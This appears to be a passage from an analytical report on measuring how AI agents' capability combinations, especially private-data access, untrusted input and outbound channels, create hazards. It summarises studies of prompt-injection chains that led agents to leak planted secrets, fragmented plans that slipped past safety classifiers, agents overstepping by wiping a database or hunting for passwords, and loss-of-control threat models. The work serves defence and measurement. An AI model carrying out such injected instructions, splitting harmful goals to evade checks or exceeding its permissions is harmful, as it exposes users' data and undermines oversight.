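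The multiplicative measure can't be calculated for the lethal trifecta if theft is impossible without all three ingredients, because the rates for single ingredients and pairs are then zero and the formula divides by zero. The additive measure still works. For three capabilities, it is the rate with all three, minus the rates for the three pairs, plus the rates for the three single capabilities, minus the baseline. For the trifecta, every term except the first is zero, so the interaction equals the full rate with all three. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* extends this approach to any number of factors, provided none is protective. A tool that asks a person for approval could well be protective, in which case an analyst would have to code its absence as the risk factor.

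A positive interaction also doesn't establish a conjunctive dependency. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* warns that neither scale points to a particular mechanism. The cause may be where the agents work, as with the payments version in the accounts department.

### How the categories change the answer

In the example, someone chose P, Q and R as the categories. If an analyst merges Q and R into "other", that category has 30 events in 10,000 sessions, or 3 per 1,000, which hides R's rate of 21 per 1,000. The Gini of the counts also falls from 0.45 to 0.25, although the agents have not changed.

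Finer categories can change the ranking too. Suppose P covers ten kinds of mail access, each with 9,000 sessions and nine events, and an analyst counts them separately. R then has the largest share of events, at 17.5%, whereas P had 75% as a single category. The exposure-weighted Gini stays at 0.165, because splitting a category into parts with equal rates doesn't change the Lorenz curve. This is a good reason to prefer the exposure-weighted Gini where session counts exist.

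Empty categories also raise the Gini of the counts. Adding four combinations that nobody has used increases it from 0.45 to 0.76, so an author could make hazards look very concentrated by listing every theoretically possible combination.

Gomes and colleagues faced this choice with their maps. Rates for smaller districts are closer to each person's own risk, but larger districts have more cases, which makes their rates more reliable. They chose municipalities as a compromise. For agents, one starting point is to count each capability that an operator can grant or withhold separately, as suggested earlier, but some combinations of these capabilities will have few sessions.

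### Few events, or none

R's rate is based on 21 events. If events are independent, a 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 13 to 32 per 1,000 sessions, so R is clearly worse than P. With a tenth of the data, the firm would have 100 sessions of R and expect about two events. It would have about a one-in-eight chance of seeing none, in which case R would look like the safest of the three. If one attacker causes several events at once, the uncertainty is larger.

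Sparse data also make hazards look concentrated when they aren't. If 100 equally hazardous and equally used combinations produce only ten events, at least 90 of them have no events, so the Gini is at least 0.90. Criminologists have the same problem when a map has more street segments than crimes. *More Places than Crimes* (Bernasco and Steenbeek) proposes generalized versions of the Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient to correct the bias. In the example, one event in each of ten combinations would be a fairer baseline than perfect equality, because ten events can't be spread more evenly.

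Many combinations will have no record at all. Thirty capabilities form 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If a firm's 100,000 sessions were spread evenly over the triples, with one triple per session, each would have about 25 sessions. Seeing no event in 25 sessions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, more than five times R's. And real use is unlikely to be spread evenly, so many triples would have no sessions. A combination with no sessions has no measured hazard rate, and an analyst who enters a zero for it is guessing. (How much data a usable estimate would need is a matter for a later section.)

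Counting by pairs and triples can also count the same incident more than once. An agent with ten capabilities has 45 pairs and 120 triples. If an analyst attributes one leak to all 120 triples, the triples' shares add up to far more than 100%. Assigning each session to its full set of capabilities, as in the example, avoids this but doesn't show which capabilities in the set mattered.

### One severe event

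So far every event has counted equally. Suppose eight of Q's nine events are minor, like all of P's and R's, but in the ninth an agent wiped a customer database, which the firm judges as bad as 200 minor events.

| Combination | Weighted events | Share | Weighted events per 1,000 sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 90 | 28% | 1 |
| Q | 208 | 65% | 23 |
| R | 21 | 7% | 21 |

Weighting events by severity puts Q first on both measures, although it had the smallest share of events and a rate no higher than P's. This result depends on the weight chosen. At any weight from 83 to 180, Q would have the largest share but R would still have the highest rate. The result also depends on a single event, which might as easily have happened with P. A firm still can't ignore severity, but it should publish the unweighted counts beside the weighted ones and say where the weight came from.

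Many incident databases rate severity on an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5. An analyst who multiplies event counts by these ratings assumes that one event at level 5 is as bad as five at level 1, but an ordered scale doesn't measure how much worse one level is than another.

### Two papers that use these measures

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, try to avoid that assumption. They use 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a database that rates each incident for ten types of harm, with separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description. For each type, they count how many incidents fall at each of five severity levels on each of the three ratings. They then compute a Gini coefficient for the resulting table using a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the Lorenz curve to several variables.

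Environmental harm has the highest coefficient, 0.4612, and malicious content the lowest, 0.3592. The coefficient measures how unevenly incidents are spread over severity levels within one type of harm, so this doesn't show that AI harm is concentrated in the environment. If every incident had the same rating on all three pathways, the paper's formula would give 0.4619, so the environmental ratings are almost uniform. They are also low. On a separate score for how far direct ratings lean towards the severe end, environmental harm comes last and malicious content first. Giudici and colleagues warn that a higher coefficient does not necessarily indicate greater severity or prevalence. They still suggest that the types with the highest values may deserve closer examination, which is hard to justify when a high value can mean that almost every incident was minor. The paper doesn't measure capability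 combinations, and its data include algorithmic and automated systems that are not agents.

*Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examines which agents drive a crisis in a simulated economy, financial market or social network. Each simulation has 10 or 20 agents, and an extreme event occurs when a measure such as market volatility crosses an expert-set threshold. The researchers rerun each simulation with some actions replaced by safe defaults and measure how the final risk changes. They then give each action a Shapley value, which is its average effect on that risk over the orders in which the actions could be added. They sum these values for each agent, take the absolute value of each total, and compute a Gini coefficient across agents.

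In one market crash the coefficient was 0.54. Averages over five runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.61 across the fifteen pairings of model and simulation. When Tang and colleagues grouped actions by type of behaviour instead of by agent, the averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.75. They conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events.

The coefficients for agents are weaker evidence for this than they seem. With ten agents, a coefficient of 0.54 could mean that one agent contributed 64% and the others split the rest equally. But the coefficient would be nearly as high, at 0.50, if five agents contributed equally and the other five contributed nothing. A top-k share would distinguish these cases. Chance can also raise the coefficient. If each agent's contribution were drawn at random from a normal distribution centred on zero, the absolute values would have a Gini coefficient of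 roughly 0.4. The averages for the social network, 0.33 to 0.40, are no higher than that.

Dropping the signs also gives an agent that did a lot to prevent the crash the same weight as one that did a lot to cause it. The units are agents and types of behaviour, such as trading a particular index, so the 0.54 doesn't measure capability combinations either. The analysis covers only runs in which an extreme event occurred, so even for those units the figures are shares of influence, not hazard rates.

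## How many capabilities or conditions must meet before a hazard appears?

The order of an interaction is the number of factors that must be present together to produce a result. Data theft through the lethal trifecta has order three if each ingredient counts as a factor. In Spera's hypergraph framework, the order is the size of the minimal unsafe set. A hazard of order one needs only one capability, such as the ability to delete files, which an agent might do by mistake.

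The order of hazards determines how much testing is needed. Thirty capabilities form 4,060 triples but 593,775 groups of six. If nearly all hazards had order three or less, testers could concentrate on small groups and would need few tests, because testing one agent with many capabilities covers many triples at once. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives a set of 13 tests for ten on/off switches that includes every setting of every three switches, whereas trying every setting of all ten would take 1,024 tests.

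### Failures in ordinary software

Nobody seems to have counted AI-agent hazards by how many capabilities or conditions each one requires. The closest long-run evidence comes from ordinary software, which researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began to study in 1999 by reading failure reports and counting the conditions needed to trigger each failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a microwave oven that fails when its power is on "High" and its timer is at 20 minutes. This is a failure of order two because it takes two conditions to trigger.

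The table shows the cumulative percentage of failures in six kinds of software, as Kuhn, Kacker and Lei compiled it.

| Software | One condition | Up to two | Up to three | Up to four | Highest order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 4 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 6 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 6 |
| NASA scientific database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 4 |
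| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 5 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 5 |

Most failures involve only a few conditions, but testing only pairs would miss 3% of the failures in medical devices and 47% in the collision-avoidance software. The same guide reports even fewer conditions for 3,045 denial-of-service vulnerabilities, which let an attacker make a system unavailable. A single condition triggered 93% of them, and one or two triggered 99%. NIST (2016) stated that neither its researchers nor anyone else had found a failure involving more than six parameters. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this pattern the "interaction rule" but notes that tests based on it are not guaranteed to find every defect.

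The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software* analysed 342 software failures that led to recalls between 1983 and 1997, but only 109 of the records had enough detail to count the conditions. Reports for the browser and server were unclear, so the researchers made conservative assumptions that may have inflated some of the highest counts of conditions. Researchers had planted the errors in the collision-avoidance software. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* calls the data "certainly not conclusive".

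Failure reports may also under-represent failures that need many conditions. Suppose a failure needs eight conditions, each independently present in one session in ten. It would occur about once in 100 million sessions, and perhaps nobody would report it. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that testing and use remove the easy failures first, so the remaining ones need more conditions. The records only partly support this, because released medical devices had a larger share of failures needing just one or two conditions than any of the software still in development.

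The low orders may come from the way people write programs. In aircraft software, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei examined 7,685 branching expressions, which are the points where a program decides what to do next. About 74% involved a single variable and 94% involved one or two. If a faulty line sits behind such a branch, the right values of one or two variables are enough to reach it.

### Why agents may not follow the same pattern

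A language model's next tool call, such as forwarding a file, depends on all the text the model has received, not on a branch that a programmer wrote. So this explanation for low orders doesn't apply to the model's decisions, though it still applies to the ordinary software inside its tools.

Kuhn and colleagues argued in 2004 that testing all small combinations is effectively exhaustive if variables have few possible values and behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. Agents meet neither condition, because an agent's mailbox can contain any text and its tenth tool call may depend on the results of the previous nine. Each combination may also need repeated tests. A conventional program usually fails every time the triggering conditions meet, but if a combination causes an agent to leak data in 2% of runs, a single test will miss the leak 98% of the time.

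An agent can sometimes supply a missing condition itself. A conventional program that can't find a password normally stops, but an agent might search the user's files for one. An operator may therefore have to put fewer conditions in place than the harm requires.

The system most like an AI agent in these studies was the Remote Agent Experiment, an expert system that planned the operations of a NASA spacecraft without human intervention. Tests of every pair of input values found over 80% of the flaws in two categories of planning error, but only about half of the engine and interface bugs. This result is a reason for caution about relying on pairwise tests, although it comes from a single system built very differently from a language model.

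The NIST figures also count input values and settings, which can't be converted into a number of capabilities. For example, a failure that needs two settings in a mail program may need only one capability, access to that program.

### Plans made of steps that look safe

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a 2026 AAAI symposium paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, tested whether a plan can violate company policy even though each of its steps looks safe. A model received ordinary-sounding office requests in finance, security and human resources, and split each one into three subtasks for other agents. In one case, board members want live customer figures on their personal devices. One agent extracts the records, another reformats them, and a third publishes them to an outside service. Each step is routine, but together they move personal data outside the firm without the approval company policy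 requires.

The two safety classifiers that screened the subtasks passed all 42, but automated judges found violations in 10 of the 14 plans. The detailed results list only nine of the ten as confirmed, because in the tenth the harm was already visible in a single subtask.

"Safe" here means only that the two classifiers flagged nothing. A third classifier flagged 16 of the 42 subtasks, but it also flagged 7 of 24 subtasks from harmless plans. A language model that checked single steps for violations found one in every plan. That model may be oversensitive, since in another role it flagged 5 of the 14 policy-compliant versions of the requests. Still, the experiment is better evidence that filters miss a plan's purpose than that each step was harmless on its own.

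A three-step plan also need not involve a three-way interaction. A rule-based check of data flows flagged seven of the plans for combining two elements, a bulk retrieval and an outside destination. Model ability also seems to be a condition. When Ahad and colleagues used a smaller model as the planner, only 5 of the 14 requests led to plans with violations, partly because the model produced only nine plans. All the agents were prompted models, so the results may not apply to working office systems.

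### Four hazards in one task

Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested what happens when several things go wrong around an agent at once. They took 618 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated environment with nine apps, and made up to six versions of each. One version was clean, one contained all the hazards that suited the task, and each of the others contained a single hazard. The instruction and the correct result were the same in every version. The four hazards were:

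- **Authority:** someone other than the user asks for a change to the task.
- **Injection:** text in a record asks for an unrelated action.
- **Boundary:** text that the agent reads suggests a change in an app that the task doesn't require.
- **Fault:** an attempted change returns an error that doesn't reveal whether it went through.

Sixteen models attempted the tasks, in 202,290 runs altogether. These are their average pass rates:

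| Hazards present | Pass rate (%) | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 69.5 | |
| Authority | 37.7 | 31.8 |
| Injection | 62.8 | 6.7 |
| Boundary | 53.6 | 15.9 |
| Fault | 56.6 | 12.9 |
| All four | 31.3 | 38.2 |

The four separate losses add up to 67.3 points, but the hazards together cause a loss of only 38.2. One reason is that different hazards can break the same task, which can fail only once. If two hazards would each break the same 30 tasks out of 100, the loss is 30 points whether one or both are present.

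Some overlap would occur by chance even if the hazards affected tasks independently. Under that assumption, multiplying the shares of passes that survive each hazard gives an expected pass rate of about 21% with all four, compared with the actual 31.3%. The actual rate was higher than expected for all 16 models, which suggests that the hazards often cause the same tasks to fail.

Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.6% of tasks with the authority hazard alone but 56.0% with all four. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 also did better with all four. Overlap can't explain these gains, though, because it could at most have left the pass rate unchanged. The additional hazards must have prevented some failures. Perhaps a model is more likely to reject an odd request if it has just read several others, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

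A small joint loss also doesn't rule out failures that need a combination of hazards. Of the failures that Lia and Dipta flagged with all hazards present, 60% also occurred in exactly one of the single-hazard tests, 21.1% in more than one, and 18.9% in none. The 18.9% is an upper bound on the share that requires two or more hazards. Chance probably inflates it, because the same model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. At least four fifths of the failures therefore needed only one hazard.

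These hazards did not necessarily have order one in capabilities, because they were features of the environment and the agents could reach all nine apps in every version. An email that asks an agent to make a payment succeeds only if the agent can both read mail and pay, so a single hazard may depend on two capabilities. We can't tell from this experiment which tools an operator should keep apart. The failures with three updates that Zhang and colleagues reported are more direct evidence of order three in running agents, though not in capabilities alone.

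A task can also fail without causing harm. In the versions with only the fault hazard, agents often mishandled the error, for example by repeating the change without checking. The change took effect a second time in 41.3% of the mishandled runs, but the app refused the repeat in 51.2%. The drop in passes also depends on how the researchers built each hazard. Injected text reduced passes by 3.6% when it arrived by email and by 24.3% when it arrived as a text message.

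### Does severe harm need more conditions?

Work on extreme risks describes many conditions that must be met before a severe hazard appears, but this doesn't necessarily make severe hazards rarer than mild ones. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) describes a "state of vulnerability", in which advanced systems have, or could acquire, enough abilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. A catalyst must then occur, which may be misalignment (roughly, the system pursues goals that people did not intend) or some other malfunction.

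*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists six conditions for an existential catastrophe caused by an autonomous system: capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. On most of the routes it considers, people must also fail to stop the process and then fail to recover from it. But Sienicki and Sienicki reject a single formula that multiplies such factors together, because the routes differ. For example, a person could do severe harm with a system that has little autonomy.

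The inference is correct only in the narrow sense that adding a requirement to a given hazard can't make it more likely. Severe hazards are not simply mild ones with extra requirements. Kuhn and colleagues note that the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because its horizontal velocity exceeded that of Ariane 4, and that a zero in one database field disabled the warship USS Yorktown. Both failures had order one. The Mars Pathfinder spacecraft, by contrast, failed after a complex series of events. These are famous cases rather than a sample, so they can't establish how severity relates to order. The medical recalls can't either, because none of those failures caused a death or serious injury.

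Even when a hazard needs many conditions, the inference depends on those conditions being close to independent. Suppose a catastrophe requires six conditions, each present in 10% of deployments. If they are independent, all six occur together in one deployment in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of deployments combine a very capable general model with an operator who grants broad permissions, and that each condition holds in 90% of these. If each condition still holds in 10% of all deployments, it holds in about 5.8% of the others. All six conditions then occur together in about 2.7% of deployments, more than 26,000 times as often as if they were independent.

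| | Three conditions meet | Six conditions meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Common cause | 3.7% | 2.7% |

In an invented example, increasing the number of required conditions from three to six makes the hazard a thousand times rarer if the conditions are independent, but only about a quarter rarer if they share a common cause. We can therefore infer little about a hazard's probability from the number of conditions unless we also know how they are correlated.

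There are reasons to expect these conditions to be positively correlated. If one general model can plan, write code and persuade people, every deployment that uses it has all three abilities, so counting them as separate conditions overstates the protection from requiring all three. Stix and colleagues also expect economic and strategic pressure to put more capable systems into higher-stakes work with broader permissions, so permissions may increase with ability. They conclude that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, but they give no numerical estimate and do not cover how capabilities combine.

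Lia and Dipta's experiment offers a little evidence that exposure to hazards rises with ability. Models that completed more of the clean tasks also came across more of the planted text. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures could also be correlated across organizations if essential institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure.

The correlation could be negative in some deployments. A firm might require human approval for every payment but not for every calendar entry, so safeguards would be strongest where access is most dangerous. None of these works measures how the conditions occur together across real deployments, so the direction and size of the correlation remain open.

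It would help operators if at least one condition failed for reasons unrelated to the others. In the common-cause example, an independent check that stops nine cases out of ten would reduce 2.7% to 0.27%, a far larger reduction than the fourth, fifth and sixth conditions produce together. A second copy of the agent's model might not be independent, because text that misleads one copy could also mislead the other.

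## How often do agents hold and use hazardous combinations?

How common dangerous combinations of capabilities are depends partly on whether we count tools that are on offer, held or used. A tool is on offer once a developer has published it, for instance in an MCP server that anyone can download. An agent holds the tool once someone connects it, and uses the tool when the model calls it. The office assistant might hold a payments tool for a year without making a payment, and a directory might list hundreds of payment tools that nobody has connected to an agent.

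The right measure of exposure depends on the hazard. For mistakes, the number of uses matters most, because an agent can't pay the wrong supplier by mistake until it uses its payments tool. Counts of use understate exposure to attacks, because the attacker's text in a prompt injection can itself cause the first use. An assistant that has never made a payment may be just as exposed to a fraudulent invoice as one that makes ten a day, if both read the same mail.

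### Tools on offer

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for the ingredients of data theft in 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. They collected the servers from two public directories and an open-source list, and took only those that run directly with one of two standard commands. They were interested in three classes of tool:

- **External ingestion** tools fetch text from sources an attacker might control, such as web pages and social media posts.
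- **Privacy access** tools read sensitive local or personal data, such as files and contacts.
- **Network access** tools send or publish arbitrary text to an outside address.

These correspond closely to the ingredients of Willison's lethal trifecta, so an agent with one tool from each class has everything the theft requires.

The researchers checked the tools in two stages. First, a language model read each tool's description and assigned it to any classes that fitted, and three reviewers settled the labels by majority vote. This left 5,666 potentially risky tools. The researchers then connected the servers to Cursor, a coding application with a built-in agent, and had the agent call each of these tools by name. Where they could, they planted fake secrets and their own web pages to see whether a tool had actually read or sent the data. A model went through the logs, and the reviewers voted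 again. They confirmed 1,062 tools, or 8.7% of all the tools checked.

| Classes | Tools | Servers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| External ingestion only | 472 | 121 |
| Privacy access only | 391 | 149 |
| Network access only | 180 | 89 |
| Ingestion and privacy | 9 | 2 |
| Privacy and network | 4 | 3 |
| Ingestion and network | 4 | 2 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 1,062 | 368 |

Only two tools and two servers had all three classes. (The server counts don't quite add up. Zhao and colleagues give the total as 370, and their separate totals for ingestion and privacy servers are each off by one.)

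Servers combine classes less often than chance would predict. Four servers have both ingestion and privacy access, compared with about 15 expected if the three classes were spread independently over the 1,360 servers. Five have privacy and network access (11 expected), and four have ingestion and network access (nine expected). These counts include the servers with all three classes. This is probably because developers build most servers to do one job. Of the 152 servers for information retrieval, 36 could take in outside text but only five could send data out. Of the 54 for communication and email, 20 could send data out but only three counted as taking in outside text.

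The last of these numbers looks too low, since anyone who reads mail reads text that strangers wrote. One reason is that the researchers couldn't test many of the servers. About 30% required access tokens that they couldn't get, others needed a database or a desktop application, and several didn't run reliably. A tool that doesn't run can't pass a live test, so the 4,604 tools that dropped out between the first and second stages include both harmless and untested ones. The servers that need tokens are also the ones that connect to someone's account with an outside service, where private data and a way to send messages often occur together.

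The classes also cause some undercounting. In their later experiments, Zhao and colleagues used a Gmail server both to take in an attacker's text and to send stolen data out. Since a mailbox also holds private data, this server seems to have the full trifecta. So do a second mail server, ms-365, and any server with a general command tool, which Zhao and colleagues describe as usable at every stage of the theft. That makes at least three servers, compared with two in the table. Three out of 1,360 is still very few, but the exact count is unreliable.

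### Do the parts work together?

Zhao and colleagues also assembled ten chains of three tools, one from each class. Nine chains used tools from different servers, and the tenth used only ms-365. For each chain, they switched off human approval, planted an instruction in a web page or message, and then made a routine request that led the agent to read it. Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once in ten trials, and 36 of the 100 trials leaked data.

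The chain that always failed consisted of a web scraper, a tool that looks up work plans and a tool that creates folders in a music collection. An attacker could in principle have stolen the work plans by having the model put them into a folder name. Zhao and colleagues think the model never did this because the tools were so unrelated. That is plausible, but they had only one such chain, and ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. Still, the attack failed even though the chain had every tool it needed, so a count of combinations that look dangerous on paper may include many that an attacker would struggle to exploit.

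The success rates come from models available in 2025, so they are weak evidence of how often current agents would comply. In a separate test of one chain, two of the seven model settings that Zhao and colleagues tried already resisted every attack. Findings about what the tools make possible stay accurate longer, because a better model doesn't change where a tool can send data.

### Tools held by one agent

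Most servers supply only one of the three classes, so the trifecta usually arises when someone connects several servers to the same agent. If a user picks servers at random from the 1,360, with the classes distributed as in the table above, the chance of having all three starts very low but rises quickly as the user adds servers, because each new one may supply a missing class.

| Servers connected | Chance of all three classes |
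| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.15% |
| 3 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 60% |

These figures are probably too low because they count every untested server as harmless. They are also calculated as if people chose servers at random, which nobody does. Someone who wants help with office work is likely to want access to web pages, files and mail, and three servers are enough to create a hazardous combination. Zhao and colleagues give this set as their example of a typical office configuration, with one server for fetching web pages, one for reading files and one for Gmail. Some applications also have built-in tools for managing files or running commands, so an agent can have part of a hazardous combination that a count of servers would miss. Estimating the share of real agents with hazardous combinations would require data on which servers people connect together.

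A much higher figure, 98%, has circulated in the security press as the share of agents with the full trifecta. It comes from *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, June 2026), which scored 100 agents in ten classes, ranging from coding tools to agents that answer customers' calls, and found the trifecta in all but two. Help Net Security reported the assessment in *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, repeated the figure in a note that relies on that article.

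The figure is therefore traceable, but it describes 98 of 100 products, not 98% of the agents people run. Neelou and colleagues chose the products for "class coverage and market relevance" rather than at random, and a product with millions of users counts the same as one with a few hundred. The scores also rest on public evidence about each product's default configuration. If a firm has blocked its agent from contacting outside addresses, that agent no longer has all three ingredients, but the product is still counted as having them. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to score an agent twice, once as the vendor ships it and once as the customer has set it up.

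Adversa AI, a security vendor that presents itself as the leader of the assessment, stands to gain from a high figure. All three lead authors list an affiliation with the company, although Help Net Security calls the assessment independent. Another contributor is affiliated with the Cloud Security Alliance, so the Alliance's note adds no independent support. These ties don't make the figure wrong, and readers can check the scoring rules and each agent's profile because both are public.

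The definition of the trifecta matters more. Under Adversa AI's published rules, an agent qualifies if it takes in content that someone other than its operator wrote, can read private or privileged data, and has any default channel for sending data outside the operator's control. The third condition is easy to meet, though it agrees with Willison's observation that loading an image can be enough. The report describes this condition inconsistently, as "outbound action" in one place and as the ability to execute tools in another. These differ because a tool that edits a local file doesn't send data anywhere.

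The findings also contain a contradiction. Neelou and colleagues explain that some kinds of agent, such as contained conversational bots, score well because they lack an ingredient. But only two of the 100 products lack an ingredient of the trifecta, and neither belongs to the conversational class. The explanation may mean that these agents can't run code, which would make an attack less damaging without removing the trifecta.

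The trifecta test also separates products poorly. Any agent that has the trifecta gets an attack-surface score of at least 4.8 out of 10. According to the report, 49 products score below 5, and at most two of those can lack the trifecta, so at least 47 must score between 4.8 and 5. Many of them probably score that high only because of the minimum and would have scored lower on the rest of the scoring system.

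The broad conclusion is still believable for commercial products. Most customers would have limited use for a business assistant that lacked even one of the three abilities: reading outside text, seeing private data and sending information. But if the combination is this common, it is a poor guide to which agents will cause harm. If 98% of equally busy agents had the trifecta and it made no difference to how often they went wrong, about 98% of incidents would still involve an agent with it. To measure its effect, an analyst would need the hazard rate among agents without it, and two products are far too few to estimate that.

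The figures of two servers in 1,360 and 98 products in 100 measure different things. Zhao and colleagues tested components and required a live demonstration, while Neelou and colleagues used documentation to judge finished products, in which vendors had already combined components.

### What people download

Stein collected 177,436 MCP tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 and sorted them by what they do directly. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Tools for software development and other IT work made up 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads, which are a closer measure of use than publication. Action tools' share of total usage rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months.

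"Usage" here is an estimate from downloads, which Stein had for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools, about a quarter of the tools in the collection. Download counts don't measure how often agents call the tools. A firm might download a server once and have its agents call it a million times, or never use it. People also download whole servers, which average 11 tools in this group, so they may never use many of the tools they get.

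The growth in action tools does not show that the trifecta has become more common, because an agent can have many action tools and no external channel. Stein counts editing a file as an action, for example, although it need not send data anywhere. An agent with no action tools can also have an external channel, because Stein counts searching the internet as perception, and a search request can carry text to an outsider.

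Stein attributes the growth to general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. One such tool can supply several ingredients of the trifecta, as the unrestricted command line did in an earlier section. The trifecta could therefore be spreading even if agents hold no more tools than before, which a count of tools per agent would miss. Download totals can't confirm this spread because they don't show which servers people connected to the same agent.

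Stein also looked at where tools are downloaded and rated the stakes of each tool by the occupations it supports. Most action tools support medium-stakes work, but tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. One server for executing financial trades had more than 80% of its downloads in Cyprus. A regulator there would want to know about this use, though it would barely show in a worldwide average.

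### What agents actually call

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which outside developers use to connect their software to Anthropic's model, Claude. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, while business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

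Stein also cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use models from many companies, in which programming took up 58% of tokens, the small units of text that models process. That makes four figures for the share of software work:

| What was counted | Software share | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published MCP tools | 67% | Stein |
| MCP server downloads | 90% | Stein |
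| Tokens on OpenRouter | 58% | Stein, citing an earlier study |
| Tool calls on Anthropic's API | Nearly 50% | Anthropic |

The figures differ partly because they count different things. Anthropic warns that sampling by call gives extra weight to work that takes many steps. If a coding task takes 100 calls and a customer-service task takes four, and agents do equal numbers of each, coding will account for 96% of the calls. The figures also depend on the provider. Stein reports that a study of Perplexity, an AI search company whose agent can act in a web browser, found that productivity and learning tasks dominated. Software is still well ahead of everything else in all four rows, so most of what is known about agents in use is about agents that write code.

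### Safeguards and irreversible actions

Anthropic used Claude to judge the circumstances of each call and estimated that 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, and Anthropic's example of one is sending an email to a customer.

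The last figure is a share of calls, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action can be much higher. The office assistant in the first section made eight calls while handling the morning's mail, and two of them sent replies, so a quarter of its calls were irreversible. If each call in a 50-call session had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, the session would have about a 33% chance of including at least one irreversible action. The real share of sessions would be smaller if irreversible calls cluster, as they would for an agent that sends customer emails all day.

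The most important figure is how often agents take irreversible actions without anyone checking. About 27% of calls appeared to have no human involvement. If that were equally true of irreversible calls, about 0.2% of all calls would be both irreversible and unsupervised, or roughly 2,200 in the sample. But the actual share could be anywhere from zero, if every irreversible call had human involvement, to 0.8%, if none did. It would be lower if firms require approval for actions they can't undo, and higher if they automate irreversible actions such as customer emails because there are so many of them.

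Supervision was also weaker on harder tasks, with people involved in 67% of calls on the most complex tasks compared with 87% on the simplest. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many. It adds that Claude sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so the true figures may be lower.

Records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, show that supervision can change while the product stays the same. By default the user has to approve each action, but new users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This approach may work well when the agent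 is rewriting a program badly, since the user can stop it and restore the old version, but it helps less with a leak, because the data may get out before anyone interrupts.

A coding agent can have the whole trifecta, so sessions with automatic approval are a natural place to look for unsupervised use of it. The 40% figure isn't an estimate of how often that happens, because it covers all interactive sessions by experienced users, whatever files or websites the agent could reach.

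### The chart of risk and autonomy

Anthropic also had Claude rate each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be acting. The researchers grouped similar calls into clusters and plotted each cluster by its average scores. Most clusters were low-risk, and few combined high risk with high autonomy. The examples they list include:

| Cluster | Risk | Autonomy |
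| --- | --- | --- |
| Building hidden means of stealing API keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Security testing that involves stealing credentials | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |

It would be tempting to conclude that agents seldom do dangerous things on their own. The chart supports this only weakly, for two reasons.

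Claude made the risk ratings, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, although they compared Claude's judgments with internal data where possible. Some of the scores are hard to interpret. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading gets a 2.2, not far above the 1.7 for sending meeting reminders, and the two clusters that involve stealing credentials are almost three points apart. Anthropic treats the scores as a way to compare actions, not as precise measurements. Claude also had no reliable way to tell a real action from a test, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest clusters were security evaluations, so real hazards could be even rarer among those clusters than they appear.

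Small rating errors can greatly distort estimates of rare actions. Claude labelled 0.8% of calls irreversible. If it wrongly gave that label to one in 200 reversible calls and made no other mistakes, the true share would be about 0.3%. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls and made no false alarms, the true share would be 1.6%. Shifts of less than one percentage point would hardly affect the finding that about half of all calls are for software.

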